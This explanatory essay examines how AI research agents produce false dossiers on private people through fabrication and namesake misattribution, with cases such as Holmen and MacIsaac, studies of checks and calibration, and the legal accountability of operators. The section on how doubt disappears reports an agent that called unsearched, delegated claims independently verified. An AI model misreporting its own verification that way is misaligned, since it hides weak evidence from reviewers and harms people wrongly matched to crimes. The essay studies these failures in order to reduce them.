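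The contrast between 3.8% and 62.0% overstates the effect of combining pages, because an extract copied from one page can go wrong only by losing its context, while an answer is newly written. MS-Agent's summaries are a fairer comparison, and they had the fewest mistakes, so combining pages still looks like the main difficulty. However, different models wrote the texts, and TrajectoryKit's small model did much worse on single pages. A dossier depends on combining pages, since no single page holds a person's addresses, employers and court cases.

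Many of the mistakes were faulty citations, but 79% of the AI-Q researcher's mistakes were hallucinations, so about 56% of its sampled sentences contained something its material did not support. In AI-Q's final reports, the cited sources supported only 58.7% of the statements that needed a citation. About 31% of the errors that Hirsch and colleagues traced in those reports were hallucinations.

In one case, the search step combined articles about a new US Space Force office and wrote that the office would feed tracking data into joint databases, which none of the articles mentioned. The researcher component repeated the claim and attached links to real articles. The orchestrator summarised these notes accurately, so the invented claim and the links both reached the reader. In another case, the researcher component invented a procedure for a Google software product, including commands, and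 the orchestrator condensed it into a vaguer sentence that was harder to recognise as false. An invented fraud charge could become "past legal difficulties" in the same way.

Commercial agents make similar errors. Zhan and colleagues tested six agents on 100 tasks they chose because the tasks tended to produce hallucinations. Depending on the agent, 9.8% to 15.1% of claims had no support in anything the agent had retrieved. The rate should be lower on ordinary tasks. Zhan and colleagues also use "misattribution", but to mean citing the wrong document, which happened in 7.5% to 21.4% of cases.

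An unsupported claim can still be true. Hirsch and colleagues describe a sentence that went beyond the agent's notes, though the cited page did discuss some of the added points. The model had probably learned them in training. Someone judging the caretaker still could not verify such a claim from the material the agent collected.

Fabrication can also occur before an agent begins its search, when a model turns official notices into database entries. OpenSanctions' *Here’s everything that goes wrong when AI does text extraction* describes a model that invented a date of birth, a birthplace and a family relationship. When an article did not name its suspect, a model created an entry with a placeholder for the name, although the prompt had told it to leave out unnamed people. Models also dropped the suffix "junior", which can leave a father and son with the same name in a database. OpenSanctions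 gives no error rate, but it reports that most extractions were entirely or mostly correct, and that some datasets needed a handful of corrections while others needed hundreds.

An invented identifier can lead to a false match. Suppose a model summarising the burglary story adds the date of birth that the school supplied for its applicant. As in the earlier example, agreement on the date of birth would turn a very unlikely match into a probable one. The model would have fabricated the evidence linking a real conviction to the applicant. No study described here measures how often this happens.

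### The Holmen complaint

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile and no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had killed two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, and tried to kill the third. According to the answer, the boys were found in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020, and a court sentenced him to 21 years in prison.

In the complaint it filed for Holmen with Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection regulator, noyb (2025) calls the story completely false. The complaint names no other man who fits the story, so the case looks like fabrication rather than misattribution. Some details were correct, however. Holmen comes from Trondheim and has three sons, and the answer gave nearly the right age gap between them. Details like these could persuade a neighbour that the rest was true. In the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed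 his children*, Holmen observed that some people think there is "no smoke without fire".

Kalai and colleagues' argument offers a plausible explanation, though nobody outside OpenAI can confirm it. Questions about who someone is usually concern well-known people, and when a private Norwegian is well known, it might often be for a crime. A model trained on little or no text about Holmen could complete that pattern with typical details.

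When Holmen complained, OpenAI sent him a template reply. noyb then argued that OpenAI had breached the accuracy principle in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Europe's main privacy law. It asked Datatilsynet to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model, to restrict the use of Holmen's data during the investigation, and to consider fining the company. noyb also argued that Norway could handle the case itself because OpenAI's Dublin office, which opened in September 2023, appeared to do mainly sales work and had no real control over the model.

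The complaint acknowledges that a newer version of ChatGPT searched the web and might be less likely to repeat the story, but the original conversation was still available. As of early December 2026, more than twenty months after the complaint, Datatilsynet does not appear to have announced a decision. *Norway took 2,453 days on Xandr, then cut the fine* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the regulator took almost seven years over a case about data from the dating app Grindr, with no recorded step on 1,702 of those days. If Holmen's case took as long, the decision would come in December 2031.

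### Checking the source

A source check tests whether the cited page exists and whether it supports the statement. A fabricated record should fail, because no page can support it unless another website has published the same invention. ChatGPT's story about Holmen would have failed immediately because it had no source. The claim about the Space Force office had real links, so it would pass if the check only tested whether they worked, but comparing the claim with the articles would expose the error.

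Software can do much of this work. Hirsch and colleagues compared each cited address with a log of the pages the agent had retrieved, which exposed invented links. A language model then judged whether the page supported the sentence. For claims that failed, Zhan and colleagues also searched everything else the agent had retrieved. If another document supported the claim, the agent had only cited the wrong source. Otherwise, they counted the claim as fabricated. A dossier's editor would need to treat these two errors differently.

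Automated checks also make mistakes. Zhan and colleagues' checker was right 95.2% of the time on a standard set of general claims and 87.3% of the time on scientific ones. Hirsch and colleagues' method agreed with human judgements on 76% of 50 sentences. Checking by hand is more reliable but slow. Hirsch and colleagues' annotators took about ten minutes per sentence, which would be nearly seven hours for a dossier with 40 statements. They had to sort errors into several types, so a simple yes or no should take less time. Even so, a careful human check could cost far more than the agent's research.

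Changing an agent's instructions or inputs can also reduce the number of unsupported claims. When Hirsch and colleagues told AI-Q's orchestrator not to use information without citations, the share of statements supported by their cited sources rose from 64.5% to 69.6% on 50 tasks. Giving the orchestrator extracts from the original pages instead of the researcher's notes had almost the same effect, raising the share to 69.7%. Each figure has a standard error of three to four points, so part of the gain may be chance. With either change, about 30% of the statements still lacked adequate support.

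OpenSanctions has people review everything its language models extract. An analyst sees the original text beside the new entry and corrects any errors in the entry before accepting it. The invented birthplace would be easy to spot there because the source is a short notice. A reviewer has much more to compare when an agent has read fifty pages.

Conventional screening needs this check less because its software mostly copies court entries, which does not create new convictions. At First Advantage, 93% of corrections followed a complaint that a record belonged to someone else, which is consistent with this. But that figure cannot prove that invented convictions are rare, because a person who found one in their report would probably make the same complaint.

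Copying a record can still produce entries for events that never happened. If RentGrow listed one conviction several times, as the FTC alleged, the extra entries were fabricated records by the definition used here. A landlord could have found this by checking the entries against the court's file, which would have shown one case.

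## Another person's record stated as fact

A confident misattribution occurs when a report presents a namesake's real record as the subject's own and gives no sign of doubt. The record concerns the wrong person, and the wording hides how weak the link is. For example, the caretaker's dossier might state that "Mr Turner has a 2014 conviction for burglary". It could instead state that a newspaper reported the burglary conviction of a Michael Turner, that the story gave no age or address, and that about a thousand people in the state have that name. Both versions rest on the same false match, but the second gives the school a reason to ask for a date of birth.

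The wording can also be at fault when an agent has matched a record to the right person. Overstating the evidence does no harm on that occasion, but readers cannot tell which of the agent's claims are well supported and which only happen to be correct.

### The fiddler and the sex offender

The Cape Breton fiddler Ashley MacIsaac was due to play on 19 December 2025 at Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community north of Halifax, Nova Scotia. Its leaders cancelled the concert after reading that he had convictions for internet luring and sexual assault in an AI Overview, the AI-written summary that often appears above Google's search results. According to The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025), the summary mixed MacIsaac's biography with that of another man with the same surname, who appears to live in Newfoundland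 and Labrador. The only public record of MacIsaac in trouble with the law concerns cannabis possession more than twenty years ago, for which he received a discharge.

MacIsaac said the summary also placed him on the national sex offender registry. The Canadian Press' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (2025) reported that he later learned the material came from online articles about the other man. The First Nation apologised publicly and blamed "incorrect information generated through an AI-assisted search" in a statement quoted in Godin's *AI misinformation leads to ‘mistaken identity,’ concert cancellation for Cape Breton fiddler*. MacIsaac said he was afraid when he next went on stage, and he worried that other venues might have decided not to book him without telling him why.

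A Google spokesperson said that the company uses such mistakes to improve its systems. Searches for MacIsaac's name alone stopped producing an AI biography. But The Globe and Mail found that searching for his name together with a town connected to the other man returned a summary stating that he had been "convicted of sexual assault". That summary has since disappeared too. An agent might add a detail like that town to a search by itself after an early false match.

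In February 2026 MacIsaac sued Google for $1.5 million in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice. His claim stated that Google had never contacted him, apologised or made a full retraction, according to rdnewsNOW's *Alleged defamation* (2026). But the previous December he had told The Canadian Press that Google had apologised. He ended the case on 29 July. *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (Ridder, 2026) reports that the notice of discontinuance gives no reason and that no court tested any of the claims. The case therefore did not decide whether Google was liable.

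### Checking the person as well as the page

Anyone at the First Nation who checked the summary's sources would have found real articles about real convictions, so the summary would have passed. Kassis (2026), in *MIMEO*, describes the same gap in an open-source tool that gathers a named expert's public work into a file for AI agents. The tool looks for each quotation in its stored copy of the source and drops any it cannot find, which removed 41 of 311 quotations in eight logged runs. Without this check, the tool's output contained two invented sentences among 36 quotations, while with it none of 34 was invented, though one was credited to the wrong source. Kassis calls the surviving quotations "attested" rather than "verified" because a match in the text does not show who spoke or whether the record belongs to the right person.

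Unlike the source check, an identity check establishes which identifiers tie the record to the subject and whether any of them conflict. Press reports give enough detail for a rough identity check on MacIsaac.

| Identifier | The fiddler | The man in the articles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | MacIsaac | MacIsaac | Agrees |
| Home | Windsor, Ontario | Apparently Newfoundland and Labrador | Conflicts |
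| Age | 50 | Not in the press reports | Unknown |
| Occupation | Musician | Not in the press reports | Unknown |

People move, so the different homes do not rule out a match. But only the surname matches, and it would fit every other MacIsaac in Canada equally well. If the articles gave a different first name, even a source check could have caught the error by comparing full names. That check would not protect the caretaker, because he and the burglar share both names.

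The comparison has to use details that the customer supplied or the subject confirmed, because the profile the agent compiled may already list the burglar's town as the subject's.

Each detail taken from a record must also describe the right person. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to find a snooker match whose loser turned professional between 2010 and 2017. It settled early on the 2021 UK Championship final and counted the condition as met because Zhao Xintong had turned professional in 2016, but Zhao had won that match. A newspaper story about a burglary may likewise give the age of the victim or of a second suspect, and an agent could match that age to the caretaker.

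### When a stated probability can be trusted

Some identity checks end in a clear yes or no, but many give only a probability. That probability helps a reader only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the records rated 90% belong to the subject. This table uses invented numbers for an agent that attaches 1,000 records and states its confidence in each.

| Stated confidence | Records | Records that are the subject's | Share correct |
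|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 600 | 540 | 90% |
| 90% | 250 | 200 | 80% |
| 60% | 150 | 75 | 50% |

Records with higher scores are right more often, but every score is too high. A reader who relied only on the records rated 99% would expect 6 errors and get 60, about a third of the agent's 185. A common measure of miscalibration, the average gap between stated and actual correctness weighted by the number of records, is 9.4 percentage points.

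With enough labelled records, an operator could correct the scores by printing 90% wherever the agent reports 99%, but the average could still mislead. Suppose 1,000 corrected records have a score of 90% and exactly 900 of them are right. If 800 concern people with rare names and 784 of those are right, that group's rate is 98%. The other 200 concern people with common names, and only 116 of those, or 58%, are right. The agent would pass a calibration test, yet 84 of its 100 errors would affect people with names like Michael Turner. A firm that wants to rely on the scores has to test common names separately.

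An operator can also use calibrated scores to decide when to leave a record out. If attaching a stranger's conviction is 19 times as bad as omitting a genuine one, the agent should attach a record only when it is at least 95% likely to be the subject's, since the odds are then 19 to 1. With the scores in the table, that threshold would accept the 600 records rated 99%, but 10% of them would be wrong.

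Lermen and colleagues gave an agent descriptions of 338 users of the website Hacker News, with names removed, and asked it to identify each person or abstain. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and abstained on 86. Its precision was 90%, so one name in ten was wrong. The 95% confidence interval for precision is 86% to 93%, so the true share of wrong names could be between 7% and 14%. On two smaller groups of Reddit users, precision was between 72% and 90%, so up to 28% of the names were wrong.

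If the agent had guessed wrong in all 86 cases where it abstained, its precision would have fallen to 67%. It named the wrong person in fewer than a quarter of the cases it failed to get right, compared with about 70% for OpenAI's o3 on PersonQA.

Reducing the errors further means missing more correct matches, and how many depends on the evidence. In tests with a fixed pool of candidates, Lermen and colleagues used a method that scored its confidence in each match, and set the threshold so that only 1 match in 100 was wrong. The method found 45.1% of the Hacker News users' LinkedIn profiles, but only 2.8% of the matching accounts among Reddit users who discussed films.

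The Hacker News users were easier to identify than most people because they had publicly linked their accounts to their real names. Lermen and colleagues argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still apply to other people, since a well-calibrated system would abstain when the evidence is thin. The caretaker is a hard test of that argument, because there may be no pages about him and many about someone else.

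In another test, the agent named 11 of 33 scientists from interview transcripts. The researchers judged two of the names wrong because details in the transcripts contradicted the academics' profiles. Their manual check caught errors that the agent had let through.

### How doubt disappears from a report

An agent can have good reason to doubt a claim early on and still report it without qualification. Wang and colleagues examined a run in which an agent had to find the title of an essay on a nineteenth-century war. One clue was that the essay's author had given seven talks on the Siege of Leningrad in 2018 and 2019. The main agent delegated the search to a second agent, which reported that the historian Alexis Peri had given seven such talks. The log contained no searches by the second agent, and several of the talks were not clearly about the siege. The main agent still presented the claim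 as verified and wrote as if it had also confirmed her education, the essay and its acknowledgements. The final report repeated that every detail had been independently checked.

The answer happened to be correct, so a test that scored only the final answer would have found nothing wrong. The same wording would have hidden the doubt if the agent had picked the wrong historian. Wang and colleagues analysed 2,790 runs by two agent systems, each using three models from 2025. They found at least one mistaken or unsupported step that affected the path to the answer in 36.9% of the runs that reached the right answer and 97.3% of those that failed.

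Errors were more common late in the process. Expert annotators found errors in 2.9% of search steps, 60.5% of steps in which an agent chose among candidates, and 51.8% of steps in which it wrote the final answer. In a dossier, choosing among candidates means deciding which person a record, such as a conviction, belongs to.

An agent can also name the wrong person because it trusted a search snippet. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to identify a person from several clues. One was a 2022 news article about people mocking the person's looks on social media, among them an older pupil from the person's school. The first search returned a snippet from a low-quality crossword page, which repeated this clue almost word for word but attached it to a "south sudanese economist". The agent accepted that description without opening the page and soon found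 a real South Sudanese economist. It then searched for his wife, her father's business and his old interviews. It never found the news article or confirmed the clues about his marriage, but it still gave his name as the answer, although the clues described somebody else.

The snippet did damage by shaping the later searches, which were all for a South Sudanese economist and then for this particular one. A snippet reading "Michael Turner, 34, jailed for burglary" could harm the caretaker in the same way, by giving the agent an age and an occupation to search for.

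Liang and colleagues collected 1,243 failed runs by eight agents built on open-weight models and assigned each failure one main cause. In 16.5% of them, the agent relied on a source it had not checked, as in the crossword case. In another 11.3%, it attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or role, which includes mixing up people with the same name. These percentages are shares of failures on very hard questions, not overall failure rates. The agents made an average of 16.7 more searches or page visits after the decisive mistake, so a long list of consulted pages is poor evidence that the agent has the right person.

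### Ambiguous names and printed identifiers

One remedy is to check for ambiguous names before research begins. Kassis's tool runs a web search on the name and uses a model to judge whether it could refer to several people, such as an economist and a basketball coach. If it could, the user picks one. If no user is present, the tool stops and tells the operator how to specify the person. The check takes one search and one model call, and it prevents the worst outcome, a single profile that combines two people's records.

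The check for ambiguous names works only when the search returns more than one person. If all ten results for "Michael Turner" concern the burglar, the name looks unambiguous and the tool continues with the wrong man. Kassis designed the step for well-known experts, and none of the studies of the tool measured how often it recognises an ambiguous name. For private people, an agent could instead estimate the number of namesakes from census data. The agent would then stop at nearly every common name, but a school or employer can usually supply a date of birth when asked.

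Another remedy is to print the identifiers beside each claim. The caretaker's entry might read: "Burglary, 2014. Agrees: first name, surname. Missing: date of birth. Conflicts: address." Readers can see that this match is weak without needing statistics. But if a model invented an identifier, it would look like a real match, so ordinary software should copy the identifiers from the original page and link to the passage.

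Readers can also mistake a match on name and date of birth for proof of identity. In the national search for Michael Turner, two out of three such matches were wrong. An estimate of how many other people share those details would correct that impression, but it would make the entry longer.

### A second model as checker

An operator could ask another model to review each match. This removes most errors if the two models fail on different records. If an agent attaches 1,000 records and 100 are wrong, a checker that misses one in ten of the wrong records would leave 10 errors. A checker that tends to make the same mistakes as the agent, and so misses six in ten, would leave 60.

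Models share many errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice tests. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If the questions had four options, random choices among the three wrong ones would agree 33% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more between accurate models, and between models that shared a developer or a base architecture. A more accurate checker from the same company as the agent may therefore make fewer errors, with a larger share of them matching the agent's.

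The 60% figure does not apply directly to dossiers. Whether a record belongs to the subject is a yes-or-no question, so two models that both get it wrong must give the same answer. An operator needs to know how often the checker errs on the records that the agent got wrong, and none of these studies measured that for records about people.

A model is especially bad at catching its own errors. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models reviewed wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had written them. Each was more likely to accept its own errors than those of other models, with odds 2.32 to 8.53 times as high. At those ratios, a model that accepted 20% of another model's wrong answers would accept 37% to 68% of its own.

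Using a different model for the second review helps somewhat. *When Does a Second Model Help?* found a 52.2% overlap in the problems two reviews flagged when one model did both, and 37% to 46% when different models did them. Changing the type of software may not add much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models at grading work against a list of criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one specialised model's confident errors, even after instructions that addressed a suspected cause.

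Some shared errors can be detected through contradictions, for instance when models answer a question and its negation in incompatible ways. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) uses such contradictions to estimate a minimum rate of shared error without knowing the right answers, but notes that the method misses errors that are internally consistent. Attributing a namesake's conviction to the subject is usually an error of this kind. The court file, the newspaper and the prison record all agree about the burglar, and only a comparison with the caretaker's own details could show that they concern someone else. If the agent and the checker both see a story with no age or address, they may both be wrong because they lack the same evidence. A checker is more useful if it sees the original records and the subject's application form, and if its task is to look for conflicts,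 as in the two-model system at OpenSanctions.

A checker can also read the log of the agent's whole run. Wang and colleagues built one that lists the agent's claims, looks for evidence for each, and traces which later steps relied on unsupported claims. It raised the F1 score for finding faulty steps from 22–34% to 48–55%, depending on the model, but identified the first faulty step in at most 24% of runs. The best checker that Liang and colleagues tested found the exact decisive mistake in 45% of runs, though it was told that every run had failed. When they gave its corrections to the agent Kimi-K2.6, 17.4% of the failed runs they tried to repair reached the right answer, compared with 9.4% when the agent simply started again.

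### Human reviewers

People can make phone calls, read a court file and notice that two photographs differ, but careful review takes time. Seven experts working with Wang and colleagues each spent more than 300 hours on the 2,790 runs, or about 45 minutes of expert time per run, even though models had already suggested where the errors might be. A firm that sells a dossier for a few dollars cannot pay for that on every order. It could reserve the time for claims that would lose someone a job or a home, but only if the agent marks which of those are doubtful instead of wording them all confidently.

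Reviewers may also show automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other available evidence contradicts it. Psychologists have observed it in simulated flying and other tasks. Clifton van der Linden, a McMaster University researcher who has studied AI misinformation, told The Globe and Mail that there is evidence that lay users see AI summaries as authoritative. The First Nation's leaders were not trained reviewers, but they were the last people who could have caught the error before the cancellation. In their apology, they attributed the decision to the AI-assisted search and did not mention the articles behind it.

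None of this measures how often a screening firm's staff would approve an agent's false match. One way to limit reviewers' deference to the agent is to hide its verdict until they have made a decision. Liang and colleagues did this in a test of software that graded proposed corrections. A person who could not see the software's grades judged 872 items, rejecting 30 of the 713 that the software had passed and accepting 43 of the 159 that it had failed. A reviewer who had seen the grades first might have agreed with the software more often. A dossier firm could give the reviewer the court record and the applicant's form side by side, without the agent's conclusion.

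### Conventional reports hide doubt too

Defenders of AI agents can reply that background-check companies have always presented matches as facts. But some people might not have lost a job if First Advantage had shown how doubtful the matches were in the wrong-person records it later corrected. Merging the accepted records into one entry also hides any conflict between them. Some systems measure the doubt by computing a match weight for every pair of records, but the customer never sees it.

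The reply is right about the wording, but it does less to excuse the agents, because a conventional entry often keeps details that an AI summary drops. If a court listing includes a case number, the school can request the file and compare dates of birth, which it can't do with only "past legal difficulties." A fixed matching rule also treats every subject alike, so the FTC could describe exactly which strangers would pass RealPage's rule, whereas an agent may weigh the same evidence differently from one run to the next.

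Unlike conventional software, agents can explain in plain words why a match is doubtful, but careful wording does not always protect the subject. TransUnion claimed only a matching name in its alert, and the car salesman still turned Sergio Ramirez away. An employer with fifty applicants may reject the one with a possible conviction without finding out whose it is. When an accusation rests on a name alone, it is safer for the agent to leave the record out and ask the customer for another identifier.

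## Who is answerable for a wrong dossier

If the school rejects the caretaker because his dossier lists the burglar's conviction, everyone involved can blame somebody else. The court recorded the conviction accurately. The company that developed the language model knows nothing about either man. The screening firm can say the model made the match, and the school can say it relied on a professional report.

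Accountability here means having to explain an error, correct it and compensate the person it harmed. A person can cause an error without being accountable for it. A court clerk who mistypes a date of birth, for instance, may cause a false match years later without anyone expecting her to answer for it. Accountability is also broader than legal liability, which covers only obligations a court will enforce. Sipekne'katik First Nation, for example, apologized to Ashley MacIsaac without a court order.

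### What each party controls

| Party | Its part in the caretaker's case | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the record (the court or a newspaper) | Published a true account of the burglar | Included a date of birth or age |
| Model developer | Trained the model that accepted the match | Trained it to abstain, and published its error rates on common names |
| Operator (the company running the agent) | Chose the searches, instructions and match threshold, and sold the dossier | Compared the court file with the application before releasing the dossier |
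| User (the school) | Rejected him | Asked him about the conviction first |

The operator is usually in the best position to explain the error, because it holds the log of the agent's work and the details the customer supplied. It can also withhold a dossier. But one organisation can fill several roles. Google develops the model behind its AI Overviews and also runs the service, while an employer who types an applicant's name into a chatbot is a user making some of the choices an operator would normally make. Most legal disputes arise where the roles overlap like this.

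### The accuracy standard

The FCRA requires "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy", so an error alone does not prove a violation. Courts generally ask how much harm an error could do and how much it would have cost to prevent.

Suppose a firm's agent writes 10,000 dossiers that list a conviction, and 1,000 of those convictions belong to somebody else. A person paid $40 an hour can compare a court file with an application in 15 minutes, so checking all 10,000 would cost $100,000. If the checks caught 900 of the errors, preventing each one would cost about $111. Losing a job costs an applicant far more than that, so a firm that skipped the check would struggle to argue that its procedures were reasonable. If only one of the 10,000 convictions were wrong, the firm would have a much better defence.

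The Eighth Circuit's ruling on the Fraase twins protects a firm that relies on a court's own website. It gives less protection to a firm whose agent attaches a correct court record to the wrong man, because the firm, not the court, made the match. An agent that attached the burglary to the caretaker by name alone would also be using the method the Third Circuit rejected in TransUnion's case.

The accuracy duty applies only to a consumer reporting agency. The statute defines this as a person or company that regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers, for a fee or as a nonprofit cooperative, to provide consumer reports to third parties. A consumer report is a communication by such an agency about someone's creditworthiness, character, general reputation, personal characteristics or way of life. It counts only if people use it, or expect to use it, to help decide whether the person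 is eligible for credit, insurance, a job or something else the law lists.

A screening firm that uses an agent meets every part of this test, because it sells reports on applicants to employers and the definition applies whether a clerk or a model assembles them. Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Tools Violate Federal Law* says that FCRA duties can likewise apply to the employer's decision whether a recruiter, a fixed rule or a machine-learning model uses the report. If the firm bought its agent from a software company, it may be able to recover its losses under their contract, but the caretaker can still pursue the firm.

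### Circular 2024-06 and the Eightfold case

A platform that ranks applicants is harder to classify because it may look like either a background-check company or office software. The CFPB addressed such products in Circular 2024-06, issued in October 2024. It concluded that employers must follow the FCRA when they use background dossiers or algorithmic scores bought from outside companies as consumer reports, including by getting the worker's permission and giving notice before acting on a report.

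According to the circular, a software company could "assemble" or "evaluate" information by collecting consumer data to train an algorithm that scores workers for employers. It could also do so by generating scores with data from anyone other than the employer receiving the report, such as the software company's other customers or public sources. On this reading, a company that sends an agent to search the web for an applicant's name and sells the result to an employer is very likely a consumer reporting agency.

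Since the CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, courts have had to interpret the statutory definition without it. In the first prominent test, two Californian job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold on 20 January 2026. Their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* quotes both passages from the withdrawn circular.

Kistler and Bhaumik allege that Eightfold collects social media profiles, location data and records of internet activity that applicants never included in their applications. Its software scores each applicant from 0 to 5 on "likelihood of success", using data that Eightfold says covers more than a billion people. Employers including Microsoft and PayPal buy the results, and often discard low-ranked applicants before a person has looked at them. Applicants can't see or correct the outside data. Kistler and Bhaumik argue that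 Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) in 1970 to regulate this kind of business. When Senator William Proxmire introduced the bill in January 1969, he described a company with dossiers on 45 million people.

Eightfold replies that it sells software. In its motion to dismiss, it argued that employers build its product into their own systems to analyse, for internal use, information that applicants provide, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). In its July brief, the company denied compiling dossiers from third-party sources or selling reports, and called the FCRA "a lasting solution — just to a different problem", according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026). Eightfold also says that candidates can view and correct errors, according to HR Brew's *AI-powered hiring platform Eightfold AI faces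 lawsuit over hiring data* (2026).

The two sides therefore disagree about whether outside data goes into the scores. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss must assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so Eightfold cannot win at this stage by denying them. Its legal argument could succeed, because the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind the federal court hearing the case, has already protected one software provider. In *Zabriskie v. Fannie Mae* (2019), a couple sued over mortgage software that had falsely reported a foreclosure to lenders. The majority held that the lenders who used the software had assembled the information, and that Fannie Mae, which supplied the software, was not a consumer reporting agency.

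The analogy is weaker if Eightfold runs the model itself, adds its own data and delivers a finished score. National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026) identifies another possible defence, an exemption for information that covers only dealings between the consumer and the maker of the report. The exemption would fit a score based on an employer's own records of an applicant better than one based on a web search. The law firm ZwillGen suggests that applicants might count as controlling the score if they supplied most of the data behind it.

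The case moved from a California state court to federal court and was still at the pleading stage in late April, according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). Eightfold filed its reply brief on 9 July, and the court appears not to have ruled on the motion by early December 2026.

Kistler and Bhaumik are suing mainly over missing disclosures and consent, and they do not need to show that anyone's score was wrong. If they win, however, the accuracy duty would come with the other obligations, as ZwillGen notes. That duty would be awkward to apply to a score, because a prediction that someone will succeed in a job is neither true nor false when the company makes it. It would fit the facts behind the score much better. If the software lowered the caretaker's score because it had attached the burglar's conviction to him, he could identify the mistake only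 if someone showed him the record.

### An employer with a chatbot, and a government agency

If the school skips the screening firm and a secretary asks a general chatbot about Michael Turner, the school is not a consumer reporting agency, because it keeps the answer and does not furnish a report to a third party. The chatbot's maker charges a fee and its agent assembles information about people, but the maker may not have the required purpose of furnishing consumer reports to third parties.

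Georgia's Department of Public Health rejected a man for a job after a search of Thomson Reuters's CLEAR database turned up a conviction that he said was not his. He sued the company, and in *Kidd v. Thomson Reuters* (2019) the Second Circuit held that a company is a consumer reporting agency only if it specifically intends to furnish consumer reports. Thomson Reuters won because it had told customers not to use CLEAR for employment checks and had taken steps to enforce this. A chatbot company that forbids job screening could make a similar argument.

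Such a ban does not always work. Kistler and Bhaumik cite a 2013 FTC warning to sellers of background-check apps. The warning's web address includes the point that saying you are not a consumer reporting agency isn't enough. A chatbot company that advertised its agent to recruiters would have trouble denying that it expected them to use it. Without such marketing, the caretaker may face a dossier that no one had a duty under the FCRA to make accurate. The school would not have to tell him about the dossier either, although it could harm him as much as a screening firm's report.

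European law leaves a smaller gap, because the GDPR requires any organisation that decides why and how to process personal data to take reasonable steps to keep the data accurate, whether or not it sells reports. A European school that asked a chatbot for an applicant's criminal history would probably have this duty itself, and would also face strict limits on handling criminal records.

The FCRA also does little for someone whom an ICE contractor mistakes for the person it is trying to find. The contractor's dossier is generally not a consumer report, because it is used to locate people rather than to help decide whether they can have a loan or a job. But the FCRA would apply if a city ordered a private background check on a taxi licence applicant, because it covers reports on eligibility for government licences.

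The Privacy Act of 1974 requires federal agencies to keep the records they use in decisions about people accurate enough to ensure fairness. It protects only American citizens and lawful permanent residents, and agencies can exempt many law-enforcement records from parts of it. A citizen whose address ICE confused with somebody else's might therefore have a claim, but most people on ICE's lists would not.

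### The Munich ruling

German courts have approached the same problem through reputation law, which does not depend on what the report is for. In January 2026 a Munich publishing group found that searching Google for the name of its online shop and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, produced an AI Overview that began by confirming the suspicion. The overview linked the publisher to companies that ran subscription traps and described how the supposed fraud worked.

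The error was a misattribution. The first source the overview cited was a law firm's article warning about other companies, and it did not mention the publisher. None of the linked pages connected the publisher to those companies. The publisher complained on 2 February, and Google replied by email that it could not process a complaint sent to that address and pointed to an online form. A similar overview appeared on 10 February. Later versions told readers not to confuse the publisher with the disreputable company.

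On 28 May 2026, Munich Regional Court I ordered Google to stop making most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach (*Final Judgment*, case 26 O 869/26). German law normally treats a search engine as an indirect participant in other people's statements, so it must act only when someone notifies it of an obvious violation. The court treated Google as directly responsible because the overview answered the question in its own words and structure and contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages.

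Google argued that users could see the links and check them. The court replied that readers could understand the overview without opening the links, just as they can understand a newspaper's front page on its own, and that people are not generally excused for a statement because others could disprove it. The court also said a summary would be much less useful if people had to check every link. The overview carried no warning that it might be unreliable, so it is not entirely clear from the ruling what difference a prominent warning would have made.

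The judges also worried that the publisher would otherwise have nobody to sue, because the websites had not made the false statement and Google would have had to act only if the falsehood was obvious. The judges considered a milder rule under which Google would have to check an overview after a complaint, but Google had not done even that. Google had to prove that the damaging factual claims were true, and anonymous customer reviews were not enough.

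The court rejected two of the publisher's objections. One was to a claim about a debt-collection agency, which the court did not consider damaging enough to require Google to prove it. The other was to a statement that the overviews did not contain. The order is provisional, and German procedure allows an appeal. Because the plaintiffs were companies, the court did not apply the GDPR, which a private person like the caretaker could also have invoked.

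Other German courts have reached related conclusions under different laws. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* describes a Hamburg ruling against a chatbot's fabrication, a Frankfurt ruling that accepted liability in principle under competition law, and a ruling from Hamm in May 2026. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which may settle the question nationwide.

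### American defamation cases

The best-known American ruling favoured the AI company. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit from a web link. It replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. This was fabricated, as the suit did not mention Walters. Riehl had a copy of the complaint, soon found that the accusation was false, and never published it.

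Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and a Georgia state court ruled against him in May 2025 for three separate reasons. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, because ChatGPT had warned him that it could make mistakes and had told him it could not open the link. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, or that it knew the claim was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, as the law requires for public figures. He also had not suffered any damage, since Riehl, the only reader, did not believe the claim.

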